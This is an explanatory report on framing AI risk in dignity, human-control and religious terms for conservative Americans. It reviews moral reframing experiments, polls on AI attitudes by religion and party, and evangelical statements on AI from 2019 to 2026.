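# Human dignity, human control and religious framings of AI risk for conservative audiences

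## What the framings are and how their appeal is measured

In 2025 and 2026 churches, conservative groups and AI safety campaigners, most of them in the United States, described the dangers of artificial intelligence in terms of human dignity, human control and faith. Evangelical leaders published statements, Pope Leo XIV devoted an encyclical (a formal letter of papal teaching) to the subject, and people from both American parties signed a declaration that humans must stay in charge. AI researchers and policy specialists had mostly discussed the same dangers through expert warnings, probabilities and technical standards. Many campaigners hope that moral and religious language will be more persuasive to religious and traditionalist voters. Researchers can test whether it is, but poll results that seem to support this often measure something else.

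### One danger, four descriptions

Framing an issue means making some aspects of it stand out without changing the facts. *Green and Good?* (2024), a paper on moral messages about climate change, distinguishes two kinds. Equivalence framing gives the same information in different words, as when a surgeon quotes a 90% survival rate instead of a 10% death rate. Emphasis framing stresses different aspects of the issue. The AI framings are emphasis framings, so two messages nearly always differ in content as well as tone, and a researcher comparing them has to work to keep everything else fixed.

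The dignity framing is the claim that AI threatens the worth every person has as a person. The human-control framing is the claim that people, not machines or unaccountable companies, must make the decisions and must be able to stop AI systems. In an explicitly religious framing, the speaker argues from God, scripture or church teaching. Christian speakers often start from the image of God, the biblical teaching that God made humans in his likeness. Many Christian accounts of dignity rest on the same teaching, so a pastor may use both framings in one sentence. A secular listener can still accept the dignity claim without the theology. Technocratic risk language is talk of expert warnings, probabilities, catastrophic risk and technical standards.

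The four messages here are illustrations, not real campaign texts. They differ only in their middle sentence. Each opens with "AI companies are building systems that their own engineers may be unable to stop" and closes with "Congress should require independent safety tests and a working off switch before release."

| Style | Middle sentence (illustration) |
|---|---|
| Technocratic risk language | "Many researchers put the chance of a catastrophe at several percent, far above what regulators accept in aviation." |
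| Dignity | "Every human being has a worth that no machine has, and nobody may treat people as material for an experiment." |
| Human control | "Decisions about our families and our country belong to people, not to a machine or to a company that answers to no one." |
| Explicitly religious | "God made men and women in his own image and gave them, not their machines, charge of the earth." |

The law and the account of what the companies are doing are the same in all four framings. The framings differ in the reason they give for caring and in whether the authority behind that reason is experts, conscience, the citizen's right to decide, or God.

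Real campaign messages usually differ in more than their framing. A dignity message may be about children and chatbots, while a technocratic one is about bioweapons. The two may also call for different laws, and one may come from a bishop and the other from a professor. The difference in speaker can produce a messenger effect, a change in how a message is received because of who delivers it. If the bishop's message does well, nobody can tell from the result alone whether the framing, the topic, the proposed law or the messenger was responsible.

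### The audiences

At least five audiences matter, and they overlap. White evangelicals are white Protestants who describe themselves as evangelical or born-again. They vote heavily Republican, and pollsters separate them from Black Protestants, many of whom hold similar beliefs but vote Democratic. Catholics share one church and teaching office but divide between the parties. Other religious conservatives include Latter-day Saints, Orthodox Jews, and theologically conservative Protestants who are not white evangelicals. Secular traditionalists value inherited customs, family and nation without practising a religion. Republicans at large are people who identify with the party. They include many members of the other four groups, as well as libertarians, business owners who want few rules, and people who seldom think about religion.

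Conservatives differ in how they respond to the same message, and averages can hide those differences. A papal letter has authority for Catholics but not for Baptists. A Bible verse that convinces a Baptist may irritate a secular traditionalist, and a libertarian who dislikes the idea of machines in charge may dislike a federal regulator more. In a hypothetical case, a religious message gains 8 points among the third of Republicans who are evangelical and loses 4 points among the rest. The average change is zero, so a pollster who looks only at the average will conclude that the message has no effect.

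Kim, Hammond and Milfont (2023), in *Do Environmental Messages Emphasising Binding Morals Promote Conservatives' Pro-Environmentalism?*, caution that the single liberal-to-conservative scale in their own data may not capture libertarians. Most experiments on moral messages sort people by such a scale or by party, not by religion, so their results concern conservatives or Republicans in general and offer little guidance on evangelicals or Catholics.

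### Moral reframing and its record

The main psychological reason to expect dignity or religious language to work comes from moral reframing, which means arguing for a policy from values the audience already holds. Moral reframing builds on moral foundations theory, which sorts moral concerns into five families: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. In surveys by the researchers who developed the theory, American liberals emphasized care and fairness, while conservatives gave more weight than liberals did to loyalty, authority and purity. Psychologists call these three the "binding" morals because they hold groups together.

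Feinberg and Willer (2013), in *The moral roots of environmental attitudes*, suspected that environmentalists had argued almost entirely in liberal terms. Their coders rated 51 online videos and 232 newspaper opinion pieces from 0 to 6 on each moral concern. Care and harm scored highest in both, with 3.66 in the videos, compared with 2.21 for purity, and 2.47 in the opinion pieces, compared with 1.24 for purity.

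Feinberg and Willer then ran an experiment with 308 people recruited through Craigslist, each randomly assigned to read one of three texts. One described the harm that people do to nature and urged readers to care for it, with pictures of tree stumps, a barren reef and cracked soil. Another described contamination and urged readers to clean and purify the environment, with pictures of smog, dirty drinking water and a forest full of garbage. The third was a history of neckties. Everyone then answered questions about the environment, environmental laws and global warming.

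The more conservative readers scored 0.60 points higher on environmental attitudes after the purity text than after the harm text, and 0.39 points higher than after the necktie text. Liberals' attitudes barely depended on the text, and after the purity text the two groups' attitudes did not differ significantly. Support for environmental laws, the measure closest to policy, was also clearly higher after the purity text than after the harm text, by 0.56 points. It was 0.29 points higher than after the necktie text, a difference just short of the usual standard of statistical significance (p = .07). The evidence that the purity text raised support for these laws at all is therefore weaker than the evidence that it worked better than the harm text.

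Another reason for caution is that "conservative" in these figures means one standard deviation above the sample's average, and the sample leaned liberal, with a mean of 3.06 and a standard deviation of 1.32 on a scale from 1 (extremely liberal) to 7 (extremely conservative). A "conservative" here is therefore someone at about 4.4, just to the right of the midpoint. Feinberg and Willer also did not report results by religion. They suggested that talk of keeping God's creation pure might persuade religious people, but left the idea to future research. They also acknowledged that conservative readers may have assumed a fellow conservative wrote the purity text, in which case part of the result is due to who they thought the author was.

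In a follow-up, *From Gulf to Bridge* (2015), Feinberg and Willer extended the technique to same-sex marriage, health care, military spending and English as the official language, and found that reframed arguments were typically more persuasive. They also found that advocates rarely think of reframing unprompted. They asked 93 liberals to write an argument for same-sex marriage that would convince conservatives, with a chance at a $50 bonus for those who succeeded. Only 9% wrote something that fit conservative values, and 34% wrote something that contradicted them.

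Later researchers have had less success. Kim and colleagues gave 705 American adults a short environmental message that stressed loyalty, authority or purity, or a plain one that stressed none of these. None of the moral messages narrowed the gap between liberals and conservatives in their intentions to conserve or their willingness to receive more information. The study did not exactly repeat the earlier work, because it compared the moral messages with a plain appeal rather than a harm message. Its sample again leaned liberal. *Red, white, and blue enough to be green* (Wolsko and colleagues, 2016) reported another well-known experiment, in which appeals to patriotism and civic duty reduced the divide. *The limits of moral framing in promoting pro-environmentalism* (Voit, Twardawski and Fischer, 2026) reports two failed attempts to reproduce that result.

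Perhaps the trouble lies in guessing people's values from their politics. But *Green and Good?* measured the values of 715 adults directly, and matching a message to those values still increased neither policy support nor how effective people thought the message was. People did think mismatched messages were less effective. In *Red, blue, and morally alike*, Reinero, Sinclair and colleagues (2026) ran three experiments with 3,455 people and found that most liberals and most conservatives had the same top value, care and compassion. Messages that matched a person's actual top value helped modestly, but messages based on a wrong guess backfired among moderates and conservatives. By extension, a campaigner who assumes that every conservative wants to hear about the sacred may do worse than one who talks about protecting people from harm.

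The best evidence on the other side comes from the largest experiment, *A megastudy of behavioral interventions* (Goldwert, Constantino and colleagues, 2026), which tested 17 climate messages on 31,324 US residents. One message, which Feinberg and Willer helped to write, used language close to religious. It described American landscapes as "sacred" and had participants reflect on how sinful it would be to lose them. Compared with no message, it raised a combined score for donations and pledges to move money out of fossil fuels by 6 percentage points. The gain was 7 points among Republicans, on whom most of the other messages had little effect. The message also produced the largest increase in real donations.

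This result is encouraging for anyone who wants to talk to conservatives about the sacred. But participants wrote answers and rated their disgust as well as reading, so the vocabulary may not explain the whole effect. The effect was also similar among Republicans (7 points) and in the whole sample (6 points), so it doesn't show that Republicans respond to such language more than other people do.

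Applying any of this to AI takes guesswork. Human dignity does not fit neatly into the five families, because a message about protecting people from harm sounds like care, one about the person as sacred sounds like purity, and a dignity message can be both. Reframing was also meant to narrow a partisan divide, and there is less of a divide to narrow where conservatives already share the worry.

### Agreement, persuasion, policy and votes

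A researcher can measure whether people agree with a statement, whether a message changes their opinion, whether they support a particular policy, or how they vote. A result on one of these measures is easy to mistake for a result on another.

Suppose a pollster reads 1,000 religious conservatives the sentence "Machines must never rule over people", and 600 agree. This doesn't show that the sentence persuaded anyone, because the same 600 might already have agreed. To measure persuasion, the pollster needs a randomized trial in which half the sample reads a message built on that sentence, the other half reads nothing, and both halves then answer a question about a law on AI testing. If 60% of each half support the law, the message had no overall effect on support, however much people like it. If support is 35% without the message and 41% with it, the message persuaded some people, even though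 most still do not back the law.

Some of the 600 may not hold the view, because survey respondents tend to agree with whatever statement they hear, a habit called acquiescence bias. *Acquiescence bias inflates estimates of conspiratorial beliefs and political misperceptions* documents this bias in surveys of conspiracy beliefs, and the polling firm Langer Research warns that agree-or-disagree questions distort survey data more generally.

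People can also share a value but oppose a law that promotes it. A conservative may want humans in control of AI but distrust the agency that would enforce the law. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) therefore examines the features of a proposal separately, such as whether it puts safety or innovation first and whether governments or private firms develop it. Policy support can also differ from personal intentions. In an experiment that Kim and colleagues review, Hurst and Stern raised conservatives' support for moving away from fossil fuels but found little effect on what they intended to do themselves.

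Votes are even harder to change. Voelkel and Feinberg (2018), in *Morally reframed arguments can affect support for political candidates*, found that an argument about loyalty lowered conservatives' support for Donald Trump more than one about fairness did, but they measured survey answers rather than votes. Coppock, Green and Porter (2022) ran a randomized trial of political ads with more than 1.1 million impressions, compared Democratic vote share by precinct, and found a very small effect. They note that an earlier review of the experimental evidence by Kalla and Broockman found that campaign messages in general elections had a persuasive effect close to zero. Small effects can still matter in a close race with enough advertising. But Hewitt and colleagues (2024) found it difficult to predict which ads persuade, which is a reason to discount any strategist's certainty about a framing.

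### Comparing audiences as well as messages

The claim that dignity language works better *for conservatives* needs one more comparison. The percentages in this table are invented and show levels of support for the same AI law.

| Audience | No message | Technocratic message | Dignity message | Dignity minus technocratic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Religious conservatives | 50 | 52 | 58 | +6 |
| Other voters, case A | 58 | 61 | 67 | +6 |
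| Other voters, case B | 58 | 64 | 63 | −1 |

The dignity message beats the technocratic one by 6 points among religious conservatives in both cases, but only in case B does it have a special advantage with them. In case A it is better written or better liked, and it leads by 6 points with everybody. A researcher who tested only religious conservatives could mistake case A for case B. The special advantage is the message's lead among religious conservatives minus its lead among everyone else, which is 6 − 6 = 0 in case A and 6 − (−1) = 7 in case B.

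Estimating that number precisely takes a large sample, because it carries the sampling error of four groups. With 1,000 people, 250 for each combination of audience and message, the margin of error is about 12 points either way, so even the 7 points of case B could be chance. Getting the margin down to 5 points takes roughly 6,100 people. Real differences between audiences may well be smaller than 7 points. Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020), in *The Small Effects of Political Advertising are Small Regardless of Context*, tested 49 ads from the 2016 presidential campaign in 59 experiments on 34,000 people and found small effects across the kinds of message, sender and audience they compared.

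## What religious and conservative Americans already think about AI

Religious and conservative Americans answer general questions about AI much as other Americans do. Evangelicals and atheists report similar levels of concern, and so do Republicans and Democrats. These groups differ more on narrower questions, such as those about machines that might have feelings or what the government should do about AI.

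### Republicans and Democrats

Republicans used to be more concerned about AI than Democrats. In Pew Research Center surveys from 2021 and 2023, they were about 15 points more likely to feel more concerned than excited about AI's growing presence in daily life, according to Tech Brew (2025). By June 2025 the gap had closed. *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (Anderson and Bishop, 2025) reported that 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats gave this answer that month. Among all adults, the share rose from 37% in 2021 to 52% in June 2026, according to Pew figures published by the survey firm SSRS. Older research that found conservatives warier of AI, such as a 2021 paper by Castelo and Ward, may be out of date.

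For *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence*, a University of Wisconsin report, Eom, Mackey and colleagues (2026) asked 2,519 adults in October 2025 how risky AI will be for society. On a five-point scale, 47.0% of Republicans, 48.7% of Democrats and 49.5% of independents chose one of the two highest risk ratings. Including those who answered "somewhat risky," the share in each group was between 84% and 87%. The parties also hardly differ on benefits. In the report's table, the shares who expect AI to be at least somewhat beneficial for society add up to about 76% for both Republicans and Democrats. The report's summary gives 84.2% for Republicans, which would put them well ahead of Democrats, but that figure doesn't match the table.

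Some of the Wisconsin questions are similar to the dignity framing. About 64% agreed at least somewhat that using AI in science and technology will "make it too difficult to say what is human and what is not", and 59% agreed that it will cross boundaries that should never be crossed. Far fewer objected morally to the technology itself. 29% agreed that humanity should not have the power to create AI, and just over a quarter agreed that creating it is wrong whatever the benefits. On the statement that creating AI "is a matter of right and wrong", 24% agreed, 39% disagreed and 37% did neither.

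The first two figures may overstate how large an audience campaigners would find for talk of human boundaries, because they come from agree-or-disagree questions, which tend to inflate agreement. Eom and colleagues also don't break them down by party or religion. The same respondents thought that future debate about AI policy should be somewhat more about science (57% of the focus) than about the public's values (42%), which is some evidence against the idea that the public is tired of experts.

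Many people also think AI is moving too quickly. In February 2026, about two-thirds of adults told Pew that AI was advancing too fast, and only 2% said too slowly (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, *Americans and AI 2026*, 2026). An AP-NORC poll in October found nearly the same share, 64%, according to Scripps News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026).

### What churchgoers worry about

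Christian pollsters have mostly asked about AI in the church. Lifeway Research, the research arm of a Southern Baptist publisher, ran the online survey *Protestant Churchgoer Views On Artificial Intelligence* in September 2025. It covered 1,200 Americans who attend a Protestant or non-denominational church at least once a month. Of these, 61% agreed with the statement "I am concerned about AI's influence on Christianity," and half of those who agreed did so strongly. Agreement was 67% among people with evangelical beliefs and 55% among the rest.

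Lifeway classifies people by their beliefs, while most pollsters let them choose their own label. Lifeway counts people as having evangelical beliefs if they strongly agree with four statements: that the Bible is the highest authority for what they believe, that it is very important to them to encourage non-Christians to trust Jesus as their savior, that Jesus's death is the only sacrifice that could remove the penalty of their sin, and that only those who trust in him alone receive eternal salvation.

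The 12-point gap reflects worry about AI's effect on Christianity, not fear of AI in general. A churchgoer whose only worry about chatbots is that they will teach bad theology would agree with Lifeway's sentence, while one who expects AI to destroy millions of jobs or escape human control, but trusts the church to survive it, would disagree. People who hold the doctrines most firmly also have the most reason to worry about anything that might weaken Christianity, and might well have given similar answers about television or smartphones. The 55% figure is for other Protestant churchgoers, and the survey includes no secular Americans for comparison.

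Lifeway also asked whether people would value a sermon on how biblical principles apply to AI. Opinion was evenly split, with 42% agreeing and 43% disagreeing, so pastors who preach on AI may find that many listeners would prefer another subject. Men were more interested than women (51% to 34%), and people aged 30 to 49 were much more interested than those over 65 (53% to 33%).

Believers use AI despite worry about its effect on the faith. In January 2024 an American Bible Society survey found that practising Christians and the "Scripture-engaged", people whose choices and relationships are shaped by the Bible, were more sceptical of AI than the public, according to Christian Today's *Practising Christians more sceptical of artificial intelligence*. Two years later the society surveyed 2,649 adults and found the Scripture-engaged more optimistic than other people about the benefits of using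 AI, as K-LOVE's *New Data* (2026) reported. Some 32% of the Scripture-engaged used it at least monthly for insight into the Bible. Christianity Daily's *Barna Survey Finds Nearly Half of Practicing Christians Trust AI* reported a Barna Group finding that 48% of practising Christians trust AI to help them grow spiritually. The two American Bible Society surveys do not necessarily show that devout Americans reversed their view of AI, because people can be optimistic about using a tool and sceptical about the technology as a whole. Still, these results make it hard to describe devout Christians as a group that recoils from AI.

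### Evangelicals and atheists on the same questions

Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence* polled both religious and secular people about AI in general, so their views can be compared. The polling firm surveyed 1,067 likely voters in spring 2025 with the Heartland Institute, a free-market think tank. Respondents chose their own religious label, with "Evangelical Christian" and "Protestant" as separate options.

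| Group | People | Very or somewhat concerned about AI | Expect AI to be used more to control individuals than to empower them | Support a law making AI protect constitutional rights | Support a basic income paid for by taxing big tech companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evangelical | 189 | 69% | 45% | 78% | 64% |
| Protestant | 211 | 77% | 41% | 83% | 53% |
| Catholic | 256 | 73% | 42% | 79% | 65% |
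| Atheist | 90 | 71% | 50% | 84% | 81% |
| Conservative | 374 | 73% | 42% | 79% | 60% |
| Liberal | 296 | 74% | 46% | 83% | 72% |
| Republican | 352 | 70% | 43% | 80% | 55% |
| Democrat | 373 | 74% | 38% | 77% | 65% |

The share of evangelicals concerned about AI is within two points of the share of atheists. With groups this small, only a gap of about 11 points or more would be unlikely to arise by chance, so the poll can't rule out a moderate difference in either direction, though it makes a very large one unlikely. Age made more difference than religion. Among voters aged 65 and over, 82% were concerned, compared with 63% of those under 30.

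The question about control is about whether AI will be used to control individuals, not whether humans can control AI, which is the concern in the human-control framing. A person could expect governments to use AI for surveillance and still think that engineers have the technology firmly under control.

The question about the law is the most interesting for religious framing because it listed "freedom of religious expression" among the rights at stake. Evangelicals were no more likely than atheists to support the law. This is weak evidence about the phrase's effect, since the pollsters did not test a version without it. They also told everyone beforehand that AI "raises serious concerns", which probably raised support in every group. Still, if mentioning religious freedom appealed especially strongly to evangelicals, some sign of it should appear here.

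Only the basic income question produced wide gaps, with 17 points between atheists and evangelicals and 12 between liberals and conservatives. That question is as much about taxing and spending as about AI, and Americans were divided over taxing and spending long before chatbots existed.

Better data on religion are scarce. The Pew report by Gottfried and colleagues, with 5,119 respondents, has chapters on age, gender and race but none on religion. Religious groups may differ far more about a messenger than about AI. In May 2026, 75% of white Catholics but only 41% of white evangelicals viewed Pope Leo favorably, according to PRRI's *2026 American Identity Presentation Slides* (2026).

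### Separating faith from politics

Evangelicals are on average much more conservative than atheists, so comparing the two groups mixes the effects of religion and politics. If faith makes people warier of AI and conservatism makes them less willing to regulate it, the two effects could cancel out in a simple table. Researchers can try to separate them with a regression, which estimates how an attitude varies with religiosity among people who are alike in party, education and other measured traits.

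Palm, Kingsland and Bolsen (2025), in *Trust, Experience, and Innovation*, used a May 2024 survey of 1,330 adults to examine how religiosity relates to concern about AI. Respondents rated their religiosity and their concern about eight possible outcomes, both on scales from 1 to 7. The outcomes included realistic photos and audio clips that spread false information to sway an election, over-policing, robots that become conscious, and kindergarten children who come to prefer robot kittens to other children. Each one-point increase in religiosity was associated with 0.08 points more concern. This implies a gap of roughly half a point between the least and the most religious people, a bit less than twice the gap between women and men (0.27). Party made no detectable difference to concern.

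More religious respondents worried more about particular outcomes, but they were just as willing to see AI development continue. Religiosity had practically no association with support for further development (−0.01 on a seven-point scale) or with the belief that the benefits outweigh the risks.

The concern result is tentative for two reasons. First, Palm and colleagues adjusted for trust in science and for belief in caution about new technology. If religion affects those attitudes, the regression removes part of religion's influence, and the full link could be larger or smaller than 0.08. Second, their results table has no row for age. Religious Americans are older on average, and a 2018 survey by Zhang and Dafoe, conducted well before ChatGPT, found older people less supportive of developing AI. In the Wisconsin survey, however, adults under 26 were the most likely to see AI as very risky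 for society.

Palm and colleagues cite Kozak and Fel (2024), who found that strongly religious Polish university students were more prone than others to fear AI, which fits the American result. They also cite *Exposure to automation explains religious declines* (2023), in which Jackson and colleagues used survey data from 68 countries to argue that contact with robots and AI may itself make people less religious. If so, part of the link between faith and worry could arise because people who work with AI become both less devout and less afraid of it.

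By contrast, Karataş and Cutright reported in *Thinking about God increases acceptance of artificial intelligence in decision-making* (2023) that people who had been led to think about God were more willing to accept recommendations from AI systems. This is a reason to doubt that mentioning God will automatically make an audience warier of AI. However, accepting an algorithm's advice is very different from letting companies build whatever they like. The experiments also don't show how a sermon warning against AI would affect listeners, since such a sermon does more than bring God to mind.

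Religious belief and right-wing politics can be linked to opposite views on AI regulation. The clearest evidence is in *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues, 2025), which reports a May 2024 survey of 825 US adults about AI that could experience the world from its own point of view, for instance by feeling pleasure or pain. Two-thirds wanted governments to regulate such systems immediately, and 31% supported a ban, with 41% opposed. More religious respondents were more supportive of regulating or banning this kind of AI, while respondents further to the right were less supportive of regulation.

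If that pattern is real, a religious conservative has one reason to want limits and another to resist them, and a dignity message might work by drawing attention to the reason to want them. But the analysis was exploratory, and Dreksler and colleagues left it out of the discussion in their main paper. Each person also saw only seven of the fourteen statements about policy and risk, so about 400 people answered each one. The subject may be a bigger limitation, because a believer who thinks that only God can give a creature a soul has a special reason to object to a machine with feelings, and that reason has little bearing on bioweapons, job losses or an AI system that its makers cannot switch off.

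### Distrust of AI and distrust of the regulator

Republicans and Democrats agree more about the danger of AI than about who should deal with it. In Pew's February 2026 survey, 61% of Republicans and 74% of Democrats had little or no confidence in the US government to regulate AI effectively. Two years earlier, 70% of Republicans and 54% of Democrats lacked confidence, according to Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP*. Donald Trump replaced Joe Biden as president between the two surveys, so many people were probably judging the administration in office as much as regulation itself. Republican distrust may well rise again under the next Democratic president.

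The same survey found that 53% of Republicans also have little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly, down from 60% in 2024. Since 61% lack confidence in the government, at least 14% of Republicans lack confidence in both, and the true overlap is probably much larger. A message that only attacks AI companies gives those people no reason to think the government would do better.

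People with little confidence in the government as a regulator may still want strict AI rules, even because the present government seems unable or unwilling to enforce any. In a 2026 Annenberg Public Policy Center poll, majorities across party lines said the government had not done enough to regulate AI, according to The Brighter Side of News' *Americans are increasingly concerned about AI*. In the Rasmussen poll, 80% of Republicans backed a law requiring companies to design AI that protects constitutional rights. That question described the law in terms of rights that conservatives prize, without mentioning a new agency, a budget or paperwork. A real bill may need all three, and support could shrink once people hear about them.

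The government's role seems to affect people's views on promoting AI as well as on restraining it. In the Wisconsin survey, Democrats were about 10 points more likely than Republicans to support federal money for AI research (54% to 45%), but only 4 points more likely to support industry money for it (57% to 53%). Some Republicans who accept the research appear to object to federal funding for it.

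Politicians show the same gap between seeing a danger and wanting the government to act. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) reports surveys of about 500 elected county, city and township officials in 2022 and about 500 in 2023. Republicans and Democrats had similar expectations about most of AI's effects, but Democrats consistently wanted more regulation. But the share of Republican officials who thought the government should regulate AI rose from 43% to 68% between the two surveys, while among Democrats it rose from 75% to 84%.

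ChatGPT came out between those surveys. Hatz and colleagues can't show that it caused the change, but a 25-point rise in one year is much larger than the single-digit gains that most message experiments report. Conservative opinion on AI regulation can evidently shift a lot, and in this case it shifted without a new vocabulary.

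## Evangelical statements on AI, 2019 to 2026

Evangelical leaders began publishing statements on AI in 2019, years before pollsters asked churchgoers about it. The main documents are a statement of principles from that year, a Southern Baptist resolution of 2023, a letter to President Trump in May 2025, and the Brentwood Statement, a guide for ministers, in June 2026. The focus shifts from the ethics of using AI to a fear of machines that nobody can control, and then back, probably because different people wrote the documents rather than because evangelicals changed their minds. Three of the four come from the Southern Baptist Convention, the largest Protestant denomination in the United States, and their argument hardly changed in seven years. The fear of uncontrollable machines appears in the letter to Trump, which leaders of other evangelical organizations wrote and an AI safety group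 helped publicize.

### The 2019 Statement of Principles

The Ethics & Religious Liberty Commission (ERLC), which handles public policy for the Southern Baptist Convention, released *Artificial Intelligence: An Evangelical Statement of Principles* in April 2019. According to Christianity Today's *The Gospel of AI* (2019), specialists in business, public policy, technology, ethics and theology wrote it, and about 65 evangelical leaders endorsed it at first. It came out more than three years before ChatGPT, when people were arguing about privacy on social media and Google's contracts with the Pentagon.

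The statement has twelve articles, each with an affirmation and a denial. ERLC's *The Work of Our Hands* (2025), a guide to AI for churches, reprints them all. The articles' premise is that God made every human being in his image, with equal worth and with moral agency, and entrusted the earth to humanity alone. Most of the articles apply this premise to a particular use of AI. The signers welcome AI in medicine and accept it in policing, but condemn its use for sexual purposes or to suppress free expression. They want humans to oversee or review any lethal action that AI makes possible in war. They also want the public, not just developers and governments, to have a say in AI policy, but they propose no particular law.

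The signers expect AI that will "far surpass many human abilities" but write that they "do not fear what is to come", because nothing humans create can thwart God's plan. They come closest to addressing loss of control when they say that people should never delegate to AI, however advanced, the authority to govern that God gave to humans. This rule doesn't cover a machine that takes control against its makers' wishes.

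Early critics had other complaints. David Brenner, a founding member of AI and Faith, told Christianity Today that the statement was stronger on theology than on the practical issues of cutting-edge technology. Tripp Parker, a machine learning leader at Amazon who had reviewed it before publication, found it "anemic" on how sin affects the development of AI. In *Evangelicals take on artificial intelligence* (The Wall Street Journal, 2019), an evangelical AI scientist called the statement disappointing and said that real AI is mindless.

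### The argument from the image of God

The Southern Baptist texts all start from the premise that God made humans in his image, so a person's worth comes from the status God gave them and doesn't depend on what they can do. This matters for AI because machines keep getting more capable, and on this view greater ability doesn't give them greater worth. If worth depended on intelligence, a machine that could outthink everyone could be said to have more worth than any human, and people with severe mental disabilities would have less than their neighbours.

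Many people who don't believe in God also think a newborn baby and a professor have equal worth. The religious version of this belief adds a reason why this equality includes every human and no machine. Evangelical writers draw three conclusions from it, each of which has some secular support.

| Conclusion | Religious reason | Reason that needs no faith |
|---|---|---|
| People must not hand moral responsibility to machines | God will judge people, not machines, for what they and their tools do | Nobody can punish a machine or make it answer to its victims |
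| A machine is not a person | Only God can give a creature his image | Nobody has shown that a machine feels or cares about anything |
| People must not worship AI or put their hope in it | Worship belongs to God alone | People who trust a machine too much make bad decisions and neglect each other |

The secular reason for the first conclusion is nearly as strong as the religious one, but neither reason shows that people must make the decisions themselves. A general could let an AI system choose targets and still be fully to blame for the deaths. The 2019 signers hold humans fully responsible for whatever a deployed weapon does. To rule out the delegation itself, they also need the premise that God gave dominion over the earth only to humans. That premise does require faith, but a secular democrat could replace it with the principle that governments get their authority from the people they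 govern.

The second conclusion depends most on faith. The 2019 signers deny that AI will *ever* have the same worth as a human being. Without a religious premise, it's hard to be that certain about machines that don't exist yet. Someone who thinks that worth depends on being able to suffer would have to reconsider if a machine could suffer. Some theologians reject that possibility too. In Christian Daily International's *AI cannot become conscious, Indian theologian Vinay Samuel argues* (2026), Samuel holds that AI cannot be conscious in the way humans are, and warns of a revived urge "to play God". The everyday version of the conclusion doesn't depend on theology. Parents of any religion or none can see what is wrong in one of the ERLC guide's practical cases, in which a lonely teenager withdraws from other people and talks to a chatbot about sexuality and self-harm.

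The third conclusion warns against idolatry. It addresses people's attitude to AI and gives little reason not to build it, and engineers who never worship an AI system could still lose control of it.

The premise about dominion gives a better reason to fear uncontrollable machines. If God put humans in charge of the earth, they have a duty not to build something that would take control of it from them. The 2019 signers came close to this argument when they denied that technology should ever be used to "usurp or subvert" human dominion. But they didn't apply it to runaway AI, and when they wrote about the future, they took comfort in God's sovereignty.

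Christians' confidence that God controls how history ends doesn't rule out a disaster before then, since they believe he was also sovereign during the Black Death. But a preacher who dwells on God's control may leave a congregation calmer about AI. Karataş and Cutright found that thinking about God made people more willing to accept AI recommendations, which hints at such an effect, although their research concerned everyday advice and not catastrophe.

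### The 2023 Southern Baptist resolution

In June 2023, delegates from Southern Baptist churches, called messengers, adopted the resolution *On Artificial Intelligence and Emerging Technologies* at the Southern Baptist Convention's annual meeting. Keith Myer (2023), pastor of Harvest Baptist Church in Salisbury, Maryland, had submitted a resolution with that title, and the convention's resolutions committee brought it to the floor. The Baptist Standard's *SBC adopts resolution on AI and emerging technologies* described it as probably the first statement on AI ethics from a major denomination. A vote of messengers from many churches is better evidence of what Southern Baptists accept than a list of prominent signers, though it doesn't show how strongly anyone felt.

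The premise is again that humans are made in the image of God, but sin has a larger role. The messengers declared that the Fall, humanity's first disobedience to God, has damaged everything people make, including AI. They also complained that developers often pursue profit and efficiency while gravely harming human dignity. They called on civic, industry and government leaders to "develop, maintain, regulate, and use" the technology with the utmost care, and said that human dignity must be central to any regulation. They therefore accepted in principle that governments may regulate AI, two years before the letter to Trump, but left open what the rules should be.

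The Southern Baptist Convention's messengers also did not address loss of control in their resolution. They expected AI to surpass human ability "in particular ways" and resolved to approach it with "eschatological hope", meaning confidence in how God will bring history to its end, instead of "uncritical embrace or fearful rejection". In the last clause, they confessed that no technology can usurp God's power. *So. Baptist Convention makes official statement on dangers of AI*, an opinion piece in The Christian Post, recommended the resolution to everyone on the planet and referred to AI's "lethal danger", a much stronger phrase than any the messengers had used.

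### The 2025 letter to President Trump

Johnnie Moore and Samuel Rodriguez published *Christianity in the Age of AI*, an open letter to President Trump, on May 21, 2025. Moore, who runs a public relations firm and is president of the Congress of Christian Leaders, served on Trump's evangelical board during Trump's first campaign. Rodriguez, who leads the National Hispanic Christian Leadership Conference, spoke at Trump's 2017 inauguration.

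The list of signers was short. The Christian Post's *Evangelicals urge 'AI President' Trump to launch advisory council* counted about a dozen prominent names on the day of release, Fox News counted 18 a week later, and the list eventually grew to 32. The best-known signer is Doug Clay, head of the Assemblies of God, a large Pentecostal denomination, and several others are ministers in his church. A Latter-day Saint and a retired Church of England vicar also signed, but nobody signed as the head of a Southern Baptist agency or seminary.

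The ministers Moore and Rodriguez call for fast progress on AI for medicine and other practical uses, "but not autonomous smarter-than-human machines that nobody knows how to control." None of the three Southern Baptist documents contains a similar statement. But the two ministers also write that they don't want the AI revolution to slow down, that the United States must win the AI race, and that there is no alternative.

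These positions are compatible if the race is for useful tools, since a country could lead the world in medical AI and still refuse to build an autonomous superintelligence. But Moore and Rodriguez never say which race they mean. In *With Letter to Trump, Evangelical Leaders Join the AI Debate*, Perrigo reported in TIME that Trump had embraced the idea of a race with China to artificial general intelligence, AI that can do any task better than a human expert. An official who already believed in that race could read the letter as an endorsement of it.

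The red line is also ambiguous. It could forbid all autonomous machines that are smarter than humans, on the grounds that nobody knows how to control them. Or it could forbid them only until someone works out how, in which case a company that announced a solution could go ahead. The letter doesn't say who would judge whether the solution worked, or what America should do if China were about to cross the line first. Moore and Rodriguez could have argued that an uncontrollable machine wouldn't benefit whoever built it, but they only come close to this, when they warn against victory "at any cost".

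They make the modest suggestion that Trump convene an advisory council or give the job to an existing body. Its members would include people of faith and ethicists, and their main motive would not be commercial. They don't ask for safety tests or the power to stop a dangerous project. Johnnie Moore told The Christian Post that he was "both an AI accelerationist and also an AI alarmist". He feared "uncontrollable machines", but also a repeat of what he saw as the paranoid policy that had stopped nuclear power in the United States for 30 years. In *How Christian Leaders Are Challenging the AI Boom*, Chow (2025) reports that Trump and his allies in the technology industry were still urging light regulation that December.

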